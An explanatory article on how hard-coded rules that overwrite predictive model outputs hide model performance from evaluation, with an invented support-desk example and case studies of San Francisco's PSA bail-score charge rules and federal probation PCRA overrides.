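# Hard-coded overrides of model outputs and what they hide from evaluation

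## How a rule overwrites a model's output

A hard-coded override is a fixed rule that replaces the output of a predictive model whenever a stated condition holds. An email service may score each incoming message with a statistical model and still block everything from a blacklisted sender. A bank's software may refuse any applicant under 18, whatever the credit model predicts. The user sees a single answer and usually cannot tell whether the model or the rule produced it. Often the people evaluating the system cannot tell either, which makes it hard to know how good the model is or how much it still contributes.

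Overrides are common. *More Design Patterns For Machine Learning Systems*, a guide for engineers, treats a "business rules layer" as a standard component, and its author could not recall a mature system without one. *Machine Learning in the Wild* (Arshid, Bifolco and colleagues, 2026) examined 173 open-source projects in high-risk fields such as healthcare and autonomous driving, and found 45 in which a model's output drove decisions. Forty of the 45 processed that output further before using it. That figure overstates how common overrides are, since much of the processing only tidies the format of an answer or runs the model again. But one category, which appeared 11 times, consisted of expert-written rules that keep outputs within the limits of their field, such as a ceiling on a car's acceleration, a ban on prescribing incompatible drugs together, or a cap on investment in a single stock.

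### From input to final output

The system receives an input, such as a message, a loan application or a camera image. The model computes a raw output, which is whatever it produces before any rule applies. This is usually a probability or another number, but sometimes a label or a piece of text. The software then checks the rule's condition, which may concern the input ("the sender is on the list"), the raw output ("the predicted price is negative") or both. If the condition is met, the software replaces the raw output with the rule's value; otherwise it keeps the raw output. The final output is whatever the system returns or acts on.

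Some rules run before the model instead of after it. *Rules of Machine Learning*, Zinkevich's guide to Google's engineering practice, recommends this for very strong signals. For example, it recommends blocking messages from senders already on a spam filter's blacklist rather than training a model to relearn what the blacklist means. The user notices no difference, but an evaluator has no raw output for the blocked messages unless somebody runs the model on them anyway.

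A discretionary override, unlike a rule, is a person's decision to depart from the model's output in a single case, as when a loan officer approves an applicant whose score would otherwise lead to rejection. Escalation means passing a case to a person, or to a slower and better process, instead of deciding it automatically. The case gets a second look, but this takes somebody's time.

Two rates describe how active a hard-coded override is. The firing rate is the share of all cases in which the rule's condition holds, and the override rate is the share of all cases in which the rule changes the output. The override rate can be much lower than the firing rate, because a rule often fires when the model's output is already acceptable. Dataiku's *Tutorial*, from a company that sells software for building models, describes a model that estimates the resale price of used cars and a rule that keeps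 the price of any functional car between $600 and $40,000. In the test data, the rule matched 795 cars and changed 9 predictions, or 1.1% of the cars it matched. A second rule, for broken cars, matched 18 and changed none. The two rules together matched 813 cars but changed only 9 predictions, so the number of matches alone would greatly overstate their effect.

A disagreement is a case where the rule and the model give different answers, whichever answer is used. Disagreements can therefore occur without overrides, for instance when a team tests a rule by recording its answers but still using the model's.

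### A product that overwrites predictions

DataRobot sells a platform on which companies build and run predictive models. In June 2020 DataRobot (2020) introduced a feature called "Humble AI", which lets a customer attach rules to a model already in use. Each rule pairs a trigger with an action. The manual page, DataRobot's *Set up humility rules*, lists three triggers:

- "Uncertain prediction" fires when a numerical prediction falls outside set bounds or, for a yes/no model, when the probability falls inside a set band.
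- "Outlying input" fires when a numerical input lies outside set bounds.
- "Low observation region" fires when a category in the input is missing from a list of specified values.

The action can replace the prediction with a fixed value, return an error, or leave the prediction alone and record that the rule fired. The product's two default recommended rules both use the recording action, which is a sensible way to start because it shows how often a condition holds before anyone lets it change a decision. The launch post suggested using the overriding action to impose a business rule or to substitute a "safe" value where the model is unsure.

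DataRobot's *Make predictions with the API* shows a sample of the response a customer's software receives after an override. The model's estimate, 122.80, remains in the "predictionValues" field, while the "prediction" field holds the override value, 5220, and a third field names the rule. However, the page's general table of fields describes "prediction" as the output of the model. A programmer who relies on that description and stores only that field would, in this example, save a number more than forty times the model's estimate and attribute it to the model.

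When a prediction triggers several rules, DataRobot applies the first one in the list that changes the prediction, except that a rule returning an error takes priority over all the others. In the manual's example, a prediction of 100 triggers two rules. The first changes it to 55 and the second to 66, so the customer receives 55. If the two rules were swapped, the customer would receive 66 from the same model and input.

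Dataiku offers a similar feature but reports performance differently. According to Dataiku's *Prediction Overrides*, the software computes a model's performance figures after applying the rules, so an accuracy figure under the model's name measures the model and the rules together. The software also keeps the raw output beside the final one and marks whether the two differ. A separate panel compares performance with and without overrides, so readers can find the model's own figures if they know to look there. The automatic search for the model's settings runs before the overrides, so the software may tune a model partly on cases that a rule will later decide.

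### Three reasons for a rule

People write such rules for different reasons, and the reason determines what evidence would count against the rule.

Some rules enforce a law or a policy. *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (Shankar and Garcia, 2024) reports interviews with 18 machine-learning engineers. One described a system that allocated resources among customers, with hard-coded rules for those the company considered critical, which included hospitals at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The company had decided who came first, so nobody had to show that the model had misjudged the hospitals' needs. A critic can object to the policy or show that the rule fails to carry it out, but comparing the rule's accuracy with the model's is irrelevant.

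Other rules, such as the ceiling on acceleration that Arshid and colleagues found, guard against rare disasters. The case for such a rule depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If a missed disaster does 1,000 times as much harm as a false alarm, intervening does less harm on average whenever the probability of disaster exceeds about 1 in 1,000. If a model correctly put the probability at 1 in 200, intervening would still be justified, although 199 of every 200 interventions would turn out to be needless. False alarms alone therefore don't show that such a rule is wrong, though a better estimate of the harm its interventions do might.

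The remaining reason is to patch a known model error. One engineer whom Shankar and Garcia interviewed had a model that kept misidentifying the president of Egypt, whose name has many spellings. Retraining would have meant relabeling the training data, so the engineer added a rule that compared strings of letters. Another worked on a customer-support chatbot that sometimes suggested opening hours without access to the real ones, and the team wrote a filter that dropped any suggested reply containing a time. *Rule Mining for Correcting Classification Models* (2023) automates the search for patches with an algorithm that looks for subgroups whose scores are wrong, such as people under 20, and proposes a fixed amount to add to those scores.

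Only a patch assumes that the rule predicts better than the model. Data can disprove this assumption, and it can also become false over time. For example, a retrained model may recognize the president's name while the old rule still replaces its answers. Yet patches tend to stay. One engineer told Shankar and Garcia that removing filters was too risky even after the models had improved, because it might cause unforeseen failures. *More Design Patterns For Machine Learning Systems* warns of teams adding rules for short-term problems and never fixing the cause.

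As an alternative to an override, Zinkevich advises engineers to consider turning an existing rule of thumb into a feature, an input variable from which the model can learn how much weight the rule deserves. This works well for a patch but poorly for a legal requirement, because a learned weight doesn't guarantee that the output will comply.

Official guidance can treat a model and its patch differently. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which is not binding, lists redevelopment and "overlays" (adjustments on top of a model) as possible responses when a bank's model no longer performs as expected. But its definition of "model" excludes deterministic rule-based processes that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. A bank that patches a weak model with an if-then rule may therefore move part of the decision outside the definition,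 though under the guidance, the bank's general risk management should still cover such tools.

A rule can serve two purposes. A ban on incompatible drugs, for example, may both follow a clinical protocol and prevent a death. A problem arises when a patch starts to do worse than the model and its owners defend it as a safety measure. A written reason, dated when the rule was introduced, makes that defense harder.

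### Calibration

An evaluator judging a model whose output a rule can overwrite needs a measure that applies to the raw output. One such measure is calibration, which is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, events given a 20% probability should happen about 20% of the time. The table shows two hypothetical models that make the same 1,000 predictions about different sets of events.

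| Predicted probability | Cases | Events, calibrated model | Events, model calibrated only on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 50 (10%) | 100 (20%) |
| 20% | 300 | 60 (20%) | 60 (20%) |
| 50% | 200 | 100 (50%) | 50 (25%) |
| All cases (average 21%) | 1,000 | 210 (21%) | 210 (21%) |

Both models predict 210 events and 210 happen. The second is still a poor guide, because events it gives a 50% chance happen 25% of the time and events it gives a 10% chance happen 20% of the time. These errors cancel in the total. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) distinguishes average calibration, which requires only that the mean prediction equal the overall event rate, from calibration across the whole range of predictions.

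Errors can also cancel between groups of cases. *On the Role of Calibration in Benchmarking Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes an influential method, by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, that requires calibration within specified subgroups as well as over the whole population. However, *Clustered Calibration* (2025) observes that training of this kind can overlook groups that nobody chose in advance. The cases on which a rule fires form such a group. They are easy to identify because the rule's condition defines them, but an evaluator still has to specify them as a subgroup.

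### Ten thousand messages

In an invented example, a support desk receives 10,000 messages, of which 1,000 are urgent. A model estimates the probability that each message is urgent and marks some as urgent. A keyword rule then marks every message containing a certain word as urgent, regardless of the model's output. The word appears in 1,000 messages, 600 of which are urgent.

| | Keyword present | Keyword absent | All messages |
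|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Actually urgent | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Model's average probability | 20% | 4.4% | 6% |
| Model marks urgent | 200 | 500 | 700 |
| Correctly | 180 | 320 | 500 |
| System marks urgent | 1,000 | 500 | 1,500 |
| Correctly | 600 | 320 | 920 |

The rule fires on 1,000 of 10,000 messages, a firing rate of 10%. The model had already marked 200 of those as urgent, so the rule changes only the 800 disagreements, an override rate of 8%.

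Of the 1,000 urgent messages, the raw output catches 180 + 320 = 500, or 50%, and the final output catches 600 + 320 = 920, or 92%. Accuracy, the share of all messages classified correctly, rises only from 93.0% to 93.4%, because the rule also adds false alarms. The raw output misses 500 urgent messages and raises 200 false alarms (20 with the keyword and 180 without), for a total of 700 errors. The final output misses 80 urgent messages and raises 580 false alarms (400 with the keyword and 180 without), for a total of 660 errors.

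The whole difference comes from the 800 messages that the rule changed. The rule caught 420 urgent messages that the model had missed but turned 380 correct answers into false alarms, a net gain of 40 correct answers. An audit of these messages would show that the rule is only slightly more accurate on them than the model. The rule may still be excellent if its purpose is to prevent missed emergencies.

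Suppose an evaluator checks the model's calibration but leaves out the 1,000 messages whose outcome the rule determined, since the model did not determine it. On the remaining 9,000 messages, the average prediction is 4.4%, and 400 messages, also 4.4%, are urgent, so average calibration is perfect. On the 1,000 excluded messages, the average prediction is 20% but 60% are urgent, a gap of 40 percentage points. The evaluator would have found the same perfect result if the model had predicted 0% or 100% for the excluded messages, because the calculation does not use those predictions.

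An evaluation that includes every message can still misjudge the model if it uses the final probabilities in the log instead of the raw ones. Over all 10,000 messages, the raw probabilities average 6% against a true rate of 10%, so the model understates urgency by 4 percentage points. If the rule also writes a probability of 100% wherever it fires, the final probabilities average 14%, which is 4 points too high. An engineer who mistook these for the model's own probabilities would adjust the model to produce lower ones, when they should be higher.

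The example assumes that somebody eventually learns whether each message was urgent. But many systems have selective labels, meaning that the decision itself determines which outcomes can be observed. A lender, for example, does not find out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. If a rule rejects every applicant of some type, the lender gets no repayment data from them that could show the rule is wrong.

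### What the model contributes

The model catches 50% of urgent messages on its own, but it adds only 32 percentage points to the share the system catches. We can measure this by replacing the model with a constant answer of "never urgent" and leaving the rule in place. The system then catches only the 600 urgent messages that contain the keyword, which is 60% of all urgent messages. With the real model, it catches 92%.

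All 32 come from messages without the keyword. The 180 urgent keyword messages that the model identified correctly add nothing, because the rule would have marked them anyway. For the same reason, a better or worse model for the keyword messages would not change any final output. A team could spend months improving the model on those messages and raise its raw catch rate well above 50% without changing the service to customers.

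Replacing the model with a constant requires only the rule, the logged outcomes and the constant, and it shows how much the model's added complexity improves the results. Zinkevich tells engineers not to be afraid of launching a product with simple heuristics and no machine learning, and a system that runs on the rule plus a constant is such a product. Its accuracy here is 92.0%, against 93.4% with the model, a difference that hardly seems to justify maintaining the model. But without the model, an additional 320 urgent messages would go unnoticed, so it is indispensable when judged by the catch rate. Evaluators therefore need to decide which errors matter before they compare the two systems.

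The 32 points are not a fixed property of the model, however. They hold for this rule and this mix of messages.

### When the keyword disappears

Suppose the senders switch to a new form, and half of the keyword messages no longer contain the word but are otherwise unchanged. The rule now fires on 500 messages and catches the 300 urgent ones among them. The model handles the other 500, which also include 300 urgent messages, and catches 90 of those, the same 30% as before (180 of 600). With the 320 caught among the messages that never had the keyword, the system catches 300 + 90 + 320 = 710 urgent messages, so its catch rate falls from 92% to 71%.

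The model had always been weak on these messages, but the rule had kept that weakness from affecting anyone. An evaluator who had left out the rule's cases would have struggled to predict the problem. The model caught 320 of the 400 urgent messages without the keyword, or 80%. Applying that rate to the newly exposed messages predicts 240 catches, when the model actually made 90, and gives a forecast of 86% for the whole system.

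Training practice can make such a weakness more likely. Zinkevich notes that engineers routinely remove spam from the data that trains a quality-ranking model, since a separate filter deals with spam. This is reasonable while the filter works, but if the filter stops, the model has to rank spam without having been trained on any. If the support desk had instead given its model the keyword as a yes/no input, the 40-point gap would have been hard to miss. Zinkevich points out that when a simple model such as logistic regression is fitted to completion without penalties on its weights, its average prediction matches the true average on the training cases where such an input is present. Such a model's predictions for keyword messages would have averaged about 60% if the training data resembled the 10,000 messages. This would not have helped once the keyword disappeared, because the input would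 have disappeared too.

The change is hard to see in overall accuracy, which falls only from 93.4% to 93.2%. The system now misses 290 urgent messages and raises 390 false alarms, for a total of 680 errors. The rule raises fewer false alarms than before, which nearly offsets the emergencies it no longer catches. The firing rate, by contrast, drops from 10% to 5%, and a team that logs it can see the drop before anyone establishes which messages were urgent.

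## San Francisco bail scores and the charge rules placed on top

Unlike the support desk in the invented example, which could eventually learn which messages had been urgent, a court that keeps someone in jail until trial never learns whether that person would have committed a crime if released. San Francisco has this problem too. Since May 2016, its judges have received risk scores for people booked into the county jail, along with a recommendation that fixed rules can make stricter. One study has tested how well the scores predict, and another has traced the charges that trigger the rules.

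### The Public Safety Assessment

The scores come from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a tool that predicts what a defendant will do between release and the end of the case. Arnold Ventures, a US foundation, built it from 750,000 cases in nearly 300 jurisdictions, according to Skog and Lacoe, in *Validation of the PSA in San Francisco*, a 2021 report from the California Policy Lab at the University of California. The developers tried hundreds of factors and kept nine:

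- age at arrest
- whether the current charge is violent
- any charge already pending at the time of the offense
- prior misdemeanor convictions
- prior felony convictions
- prior violent convictions
- missed court dates in the past two years
- older missed court dates
- any prior sentence to incarceration

Each factor has a whole-number weight, and the tool adds up the weights that apply to produce a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new arrest, and a yes/no flag for the risk of a new arrest for violence. Each prediction uses only some of the factors. The current charge affects only the violence flag, so the two scores would be the same whether police had booked the person for shoplifting or murder.

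### Four steps to a recommendation

San Francisco's courts, sheriff and district attorney wrote a local policy that turns the scores into one of four recommendations for the judge. The least restrictive is release with no active supervision, where the defendant only gets reminders of court dates. Minimum supervision adds a phone check-in twice a week, and "assertive case management" requires contact four times a week, partly in person. The most restrictive is "Release Not Recommended".

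Lum, Boudin and Price (2020), in *The impact of overbooking on a pre-trial risk assessment tool*, describe how staff arrived at a level during the pilot in 2016 and 2017:

1. Staff calculate the two scores and the violence flag.
2. Staff check for an exclusion. A charge on a fixed list, such as robbery, carjacking, felony domestic violence or escape, leads straight to "Release Not Recommended". So does extradition, or a violence flag combined with a violent current charge.
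3. If no exclusion applies, staff look up the two scores in a matrix, which has a level for each pair.
4. Staff raise that level by one if the charge is on a second list, which includes arson, misdemeanor domestic violence and use of a weapon. They do the same if the person has a violence flag but the current charge is not violent.

The scores and the violence flag are the raw output, and the recommendation is the final output. Steps 2 and 4 are hard-coded overrides. The matrix is also local policy, but it translates the scores instead of replacing them, so the natural comparison is between the level the matrix gives and the level the judge receives. The flag complicates this comparison slightly because it is part of the model's output but the matrix does not use it, so it can affect the recommendation only through the overrides.

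The defendant in this invented example is a 30-year-old man who once served a jail sentence for a misdemeanor. He has no pending charge and has never missed a court date. He scores 2 for risk of missing court and 3 for risk of a new arrest, and he has no violence flag. The table shows the remaining steps in his case under three possible booking charges.

| Booking charge | Step 2: exclusion | Step 3: matrix | Step 4: increase | Recommendation |
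|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petty theft | No | No active supervision | No | No active supervision |
| Misdemeanor domestic violence | No | No active supervision | One level | Minimum supervision |
| Felony domestic violence | Yes | Not needed | Not needed | Release Not Recommended |

The defendant's record and two scores are the same in every row. If the police book a domestic assault as a felony instead of a misdemeanor, the recommendation rises from the second-lowest level to the highest, and his scores no longer affect it.

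Judges can still depart from the recommendation, which is a discretionary override, and they often did. Skog and Lacoe found that by the first court hearing judges had released 27% of the people marked "Release Not Recommended" and had kept in jail 30% of those recommended for release.

### How often the rules changed the recommendation

Skog and Lacoe studied bookings from May 2016 to December 2019 that led prosecutors to file charges. Of the 13,411 people assessed, 3,530 stayed in jail until their cases ended and 9,881 left before then. The charge rules had changed the recommendation for 33% of the detained group and 26% of the released group. If those are percentages of everyone in each group, the rules changed about 3,700 recommendations, or 28% of the total.

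The count leaves out people whose scores alone would have produced "Release Not Recommended", since a rule could not make their recommendation stricter. It therefore measures how often the rules changed a recommendation, and the rules must have fired more often than that. It also mixes versions of the rules, because the city added charges, mostly for firearms, to the exclusion list in September 2017 and July 2019.

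Every change was toward more supervision or detention. The 33% and the 26% are not enough to conclude that the rules kept people in jail, because judges know the charge, and many would presumably have hesitated to release someone accused of robbery even without a rule.

### How well the scores predicted

The main measure in the 2021 report is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". Suppose we pick at random one released person who had a new arrest and one who did not. The AUC is the probability that the person with the new arrest had the higher score, counting ties as half. Random scores would give an AUC of about 0.5, and scores that ranked every person with a new arrest above every person without one would give 1.

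The AUC was 0.63 for missing court, 0.62 for any new arrest and 0.66 for a new violent arrest. By common criminal justice benchmarks, 0.55 to 0.63 is fair and 0.64 to 0.70 is moderate. The 0.66 is for the full scale behind the violence flag, but judges receive only the yes/no flag, whose AUC of 0.57 is not much better than the 0.5 expected from chance. *Statewide Validation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in New Mexico* also found the tool weaker on violent crime, and recommended giving decision-makers more information about the uncertainty of its predictions.

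The AUC depends only on how the scores rank people. A tool that put everyone's risk at half its true value would have the same AUC as a perfectly calibrated one. To check calibration, we need to know what rate each score was supposed to represent. The table compares the share of people released in San Francisco who were not rearrested to earlier rates from a national sample and from a 2016 test that applied the PSA to old San Francisco cases before the launch.

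| New-arrest score | People released | No new arrest, observed | No new arrest, 2016 local test | No new arrest, national sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,294 | 67% | 93% | 90% |
| 2 | 1,872 | 51% | 86% | 85% |
| 3 | 2,362 | 45% | 79% | 77% |
| 4 | 2,612 | 38% | 73% | 70% |
| 5 | 1,067 | 32% | 69% | 52% |
| 6 | 674 | 26% | 63% | 45% |

Each higher score goes with more new arrests, but the arrest rates are far from the national figures. A judge who relied on those figures would have expected 85% of people with a score of 2 to avoid a new arrest, but only 51% did. People with the lowest possible score were rearrested about as often as the national sample would suggest for a score of 4.

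Differences in arrest data explain part of this gap. Skog and Lacoe counted arrests anywhere in California, while the 2016 test counted only those in San Francisco and so missed arrests in nearby cities such as Oakland. They also note that the 2016 test calculated scores from local records alone, which omit convictions elsewhere and make the scores too low. But that error should have had the opposite effect. If some people with a true score of 4 had been recorded as a 2 in the 2016 data, the group scored 2 would have looked more dangerous than it was, and the observed rates would have compared well with the old rates.

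Another possible explanation is that San Francisco detains few people, so those it releases may be riskier than people released elsewhere. This could easily explain a low overall rate, but it is less convincing for a low rate among people with the same score, unless they differ in ways the nine factors do not capture.

The choice of outcome can matter as much as the prediction. The sheriff's office reported that in 2025, 94% of people supervised by San Francisco's pretrial nonprofit avoided arraignment on a new charge. San Francisco Superior Court's *Response to San Francisco Pretrials’ (SF Pretrial) Outcome Data* (2026) counted new arrests instead and put the rate of people who avoided one at 69.5%. The court's figure is preliminary because it assumes that supervision lasted until each case ended. Even so, the difference of more than 24 percentage points shows why readers should check what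 safety rates count before comparing them.

Skog and Lacoe use "calibrated" in a different sense from the one used so far. They call a scale calibrated if people with the same score have the same outcomes regardless of race, ethnicity or sex. The missed-court scale failed this test by race. Among people with a score of 4, Black defendants attended all their hearings 16 percentage points more often than White defendants. The new-arrest scale passed by race and ethnicity, but its rates were 19 to 34 percentage points below the national ones, which a reader who saw only the word "calibrated" could easily miss.

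### Outcomes that nobody can observe

All of these accuracy figures describe the 9,881 people who left jail before their cases ended. The 3,530 who stayed in jail had little opportunity to miss court or commit a new crime in the city, so their clean records don't show what they would have done if released. This is the same selective labels problem as with the lender's rejected applicants. The tool also rated the detained group as riskier. It flagged 31% of them for violence, compared with 12% of the released group, and gave them an average new-arrest score of 4.09, compared with 3.23.

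Suppose police book 100 people on charges that force a "Release Not Recommended". Judges release 27 of them, in line with the city's rate for such recommendations, and 8 of the 27 have a new arrest, an observed rate of 30%. The data alone cannot show what the rate would have been if judges had released all 100. It could be anywhere from 8%, if none of the 73 detained people had a new arrest, to 81%, if all of them did.

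The 73 may not resemble the 27, because judges presumably had reasons for choosing whom to release. They may have seen a weak police account or a relative willing to take the person in. Skog and Lacoe found that race and ethnicity no longer predicted detention once they took the scores into account. That is some reassurance about selection by race or ethnicity, but it doesn't rule out selection based on things the judge saw that aren't in the data set.

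If the exclusion rule had bound the judges, there would have been no outcomes for these people, and the range would have run from 0% to 100%. But judges were free to disagree, and others got out later or on bail, so 36% of the released group, roughly 3,500 people, had a "Release Not Recommended". Their outcomes could be compared with the prediction. The judges' discretionary overrides thus preserved much of the evidence that strictly applying the hard-coded ones would have eliminated.

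Skog and Lacoe had the data to compare the recommendation from the scores alone with the one after the charge rules. They announce a test of how the local policy changes predictive accuracy, but their report doesn't include the result. Every AUC in it is for the PSA's own scales, so the public has no accuracy figures for the recommendation that judges received.

Such a test would compare released people who had the same scores but different recommendations because of a charge rule. If those with the stricter recommendation later had more arrests, the rules would be adding information. Selective labels would still make the result harder to interpret in San Francisco. Federal probation doesn't have this problem, because researchers there have tested offense rules on people who are all in the community.

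In the report, 31% of released people whose current charge was violent had a new arrest for violence, compared with 13% of the others. This supports giving weight to violent charges when the concern is further violence. It does not justify the lists, which also contain charges such as escape and unlawful gun possession, and it does not show whether a charge should outweigh every other fact about a person.

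### Charges that did not end in conviction

The charge rules depend on what the arresting officer tells the jail. Lum and colleagues, one of whom worked for the San Francisco Public Defender's Office, say officers make this decision with almost no oversight. An officer who finds one illegal gun could book the person for three. The district attorney later reviews the charges and should remove inflated ones, but this takes about 48 hours, and the judge already has the recommendation by then.

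To measure the effect, they collected assessment forms that the public defender's office had saved during the pilot and linked 1,916 of them to court records. They wrote a program that reproduced the four steps, and its recommendation matched the one on the form 97.4% of the time. They then ran the program twice on each case, first with the booking charges and then with only the charges that ended in conviction. The results cover the 88.3% of cases in which every charge had been resolved.

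| | With booking charges | With conviction charges only |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion applies | 29.4% | 8.7% |
| One-level increase applies | 23.7% | 9.1% |
| Violence flag | 20.2% | 9.3% |
| Average level of recommendation (1 to 4) | 3.0 | 2.5 |

In 20.9% of cases, the booking charges triggered an exclusion that the conviction charges would not have. These cases made up about seven in ten exclusions. In 27.4% of cases, the recommendation was stricter than it would have been based on the conviction charges alone.

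The charge rules introduced this weakness by making the recommendation depend on the current charge, the least reliable fact in the file. The two six-point scores ignore that charge, so an officer's choice of charge can't alter them or the level that the matrix assigns. Lum and colleagues warn that an officer who wanted someone to stay in jail could pick the more serious of two plausible charges. Testing the scores would not reveal this practice. They suggest tracking the ratio of higher to lower charges for similar conduct, since a sudden rise might reveal it.

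Staff also applied the rules inconsistently. Some people booked for brandishing an imitation firearm received the one-level increase for use of a weapon, and others did not. For one pair of scores, the matrix gives two possible levels depending on the charge, and staff seem to have disagreed about which applied. Most of the program's mismatches with the original forms involved that pair.

The 27.4% figure needs careful reading because a dropped charge is not necessarily a false one. Evidence can fall short, and prosecutors trade charges away in plea bargains. When someone pleaded guilty only in a separate case, the program treated the person as having no relevant convictions, which exaggerates the effect. Leaving those cases out lowered the numbers but did not change the pattern. The figure can also understate the effect, because a high booking charge can become the starting point for plea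 negotiations and lead to a conviction that a fairer charge would not have produced. The sample covers only the public defender's clients during the first year.

A comparison with the charges prosecutors filed would distinguish inflated bookings from ordinary plea bargaining. Staff could correct for inflated bookings by running the rules again once the district attorney had decided which charges to file. Delaying all recommendations until then would be worse, because people with low scores would spend two more days in jail.

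Lum and colleagues also found a racial disparity that was not visible in the recommendations. Unsupported exclusions affected 24.5% of Black defendants and 18.1% of others, but the share with a stricter recommendation was almost the same, at 27.2% and 27.5%. Black defendants more often had scores that already put them at one of the two highest levels, where an exclusion makes little or no difference. An audit of final recommendations alone would have missed the disparity. If the city had relaxed its matrix so that fewer scores led to the highest levels, the disparity in charges could have affected the recommendations too.

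### Policy that looks like predicted risk

Defenders of the charge rules can answer that the rules were never meant to predict anything. Skog and Lacoe say such local policies reflect how much risk a community will tolerate, not an empirical finding. A city may reasonably want a judge to think hard before releasing anyone accused of domestic violence, whatever the person's record. The new-arrest score also counts an arrest for shoplifting the same as an arrest for attempted murder. A city that cares much more about preventing the murder has a reason to supplement the score, especially since the violence flag is so weak here. The rule is also only advisory, because the judge makes the final decision.

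Lum and colleagues reply that a judge may not realize the recommendation reflects a policy. It is presented as the product of a risk assessment, so a stricter level can look like evidence of higher risk. The man in the earlier example, with scores of 2 and 3, receives the same "Release Not Recommended" as someone with two scores of 6. The judge may also count the charge twice, because the recommendation already takes it into account.

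How often this happens is unknown. The form shows judges the scores and any exclusion or increase separately, so a careful reader can work out where the recommendation came from. Lum and colleagues had no data on judges' decisions. Skog and Lacoe report that judges initially detained 73% of people who received a "Release Not Recommended", but that figure combines people who received it because of their scores with people who received it because of their charges.

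The defense shows that a city may have such rules, but not why they should share a scale with predicted risk. The form could show the scores' recommendation and the city's policy side by side. The problem with booking charges also remains. If someone is booked for robbery but the police report describes a theft, a policy meant for people accused of robbery is applied to the wrong person, even by the policy's own standard.

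### Changes since the studies

Arnold Ventures has since moved away from the design that San Francisco adopted. Its newer "Release Conditions Matrix" has no "Release Not Recommended" level, on the grounds that state law determines who is eligible for detention and that the matrix matters only after a judge has decided to release someone. The charge rules, which had been automatic overrides, became "additional guidance" for officials to weigh. A sample form, for instance, has officials "consider" a higher level of supervision when the violence flag is present. But jurisdictions did not have to switch, and San Francisco was still using the old framework when Skog and Lacoe published their report.

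The city has kept the PSA itself. The Judicial Council of California's *Report to the Legislature* (2026) lists it as San Francisco's tool, though the list does not cover local charge rules. The San Francisco Pretrial Diversion Project, the nonprofit that administers the PSA, completed 8,134 assessments in 2025. The sheriff's office checked 22 assessments and rated them 98% accurate, but San Francisco Superior Court dismissed that result because a sample that small has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

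California law required every county to validate its tool by July 2021 and every three years after that, so San Francisco's next study was due in 2024. No later validation for the city appears to be public, and California Policy Lab's project page, *Evaluation and Validation of the PSA in San Francisco*, links to a single report. San Francisco was not among the 17 courts in the state's pilot program, so that program does not provide a newer validation either. So the evidence on both the large difference between expected and observed arrests and the unanswered question about the charge rules still comes from bookings in 2019 and earlier.

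In June 2026 the court said it had lost confidence in the nonprofit's data and wanted to move pretrial services to the county's probation department. *S.F.’s trailblazing pretrial program is closing. Its replacement isn’t ready* (Solinsky Duryea, 2026) reported that by September the nonprofit had stopped taking new clients and was preparing to close.

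## Federal probation: testing override rules against later arrests

Federal probation officers supervise people who live in the community, either on probation or, more often, on supervised release after a prison term. Researchers can therefore count new arrests among people at every risk level, including those moved there by an override, so selective labels are a much smaller problem than in San Francisco.

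### The score and its two kinds of override

Officers assess each person with the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), which is meant to make supervision more effective and efficient, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *An Overview of the Federal Post Conviction Risk Assessment* (2018). Its 15 items cover criminal history, education and employment, substance abuse, social networks and attitude toward supervision. The item scores add up to a total between 0 and 18, which puts the person at one of four risk levels: low (0 to 5 points), low/moderate (6 to 9), moderate (10 to 12) or high (13 or more). The level guides how closely the officer supervises the person.

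The level based on the points is the raw output, and the level after any override is the final output. Judicial policy allows two kinds of override, and both need a supervisor's approval. A policy override applies to people convicted of sex offenses, people with a pattern of persistent violence, people with severe mental illness, and young people with long criminal records. An officer can use a discretionary override for any other reason but has to justify it in writing.

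An officer has to apply a policy override, so it is not quite hard-coded. It came close for sex offenses, where policy recommended starting people at the highest level and officers changed the level of 77% of them.

According to the judiciary's guide, overrides are for cases where the officer believes the PCRA's estimate of the risk of reoffending is wrong. They are therefore meant to correct model errors, and researchers can use later arrests to check whether they do.

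### Almost every change was upward

*Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision* (Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten, 2016) covers 58,524 first assessments from August 2012 to December 2013. Officers overrode 9.4% of them, 6.5% for policy reasons and 2.9% at their own discretion. Sex offenses accounted for 72% of the policy overrides. Only 2% of all overrides lowered the person's risk level. Officers moved half of the overridden people at the low level straight to high. Overrides nearly doubled the number of people at the high level, from 3,356 to 6,686.

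The researchers separated policy overrides from discretionary ones using officers' written explanations rather than the boxes they ticked. Officers had filed 3,121 overrides as discretionary, but when the researchers sorted the explanations by computer, 45% gave a policy reason such as a sex offense or mental illness. Relying on the officers' labels would have almost doubled the count of discretionary overrides.

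In many of the remaining explanations, officers cited factors that the PCRA score already includes. They cited substance abuse in 35% of discretionary overrides, noncompliance in 17% and criminal history in 11%. Other explanations have little to do with risk. Electronic location monitoring (13%) and unpaid financial penalties (10%) add to an officer's workload, and Cohen and colleagues suspect that officers raised the level for that reason.

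### The group they left and the group they joined

An override that moves someone from low to high risk implies that similar people reoffend about as often as those whose points place them at high risk. If that is right, the people moved up should later be rearrested at about the same rate as the high-risk group. If their rate instead matches the low-risk group's, the override made the classification less accurate.

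If people moved to a higher risk level were arrested at a rate between those of their original and new levels, they were riskier than their points indicated, but the override overstated their risk. Within a year, 4.0% of the people who stayed at low had a new arrest, compared with 32.0% of those whose points put them at high. For people moved from low to high, the new level is therefore the closer prediction only if more than 18%, the midpoint, had a new arrest. The table shows the 2016 study's figures for every upward move.

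| Move | People moved | New arrest within a year | Rate in the group they left | Rate in the group they joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low to low/moderate | 928 | 3.6% | 4.0% | 10.9% |
| Low to moderate | 358 | 4.8% | 4.0% | 21.0% |
| Low to high | 1,272 | 4.2% | 4.0% | 32.0% |
| Low/moderate to moderate | 787 | 12.6% | 10.9% | 21.0% |
| Low/moderate to high | 1,157 | 10.8% | 10.9% | 32.0% |
| Moderate to high | 907 | 21.0% | 21.0% | 32.0% |

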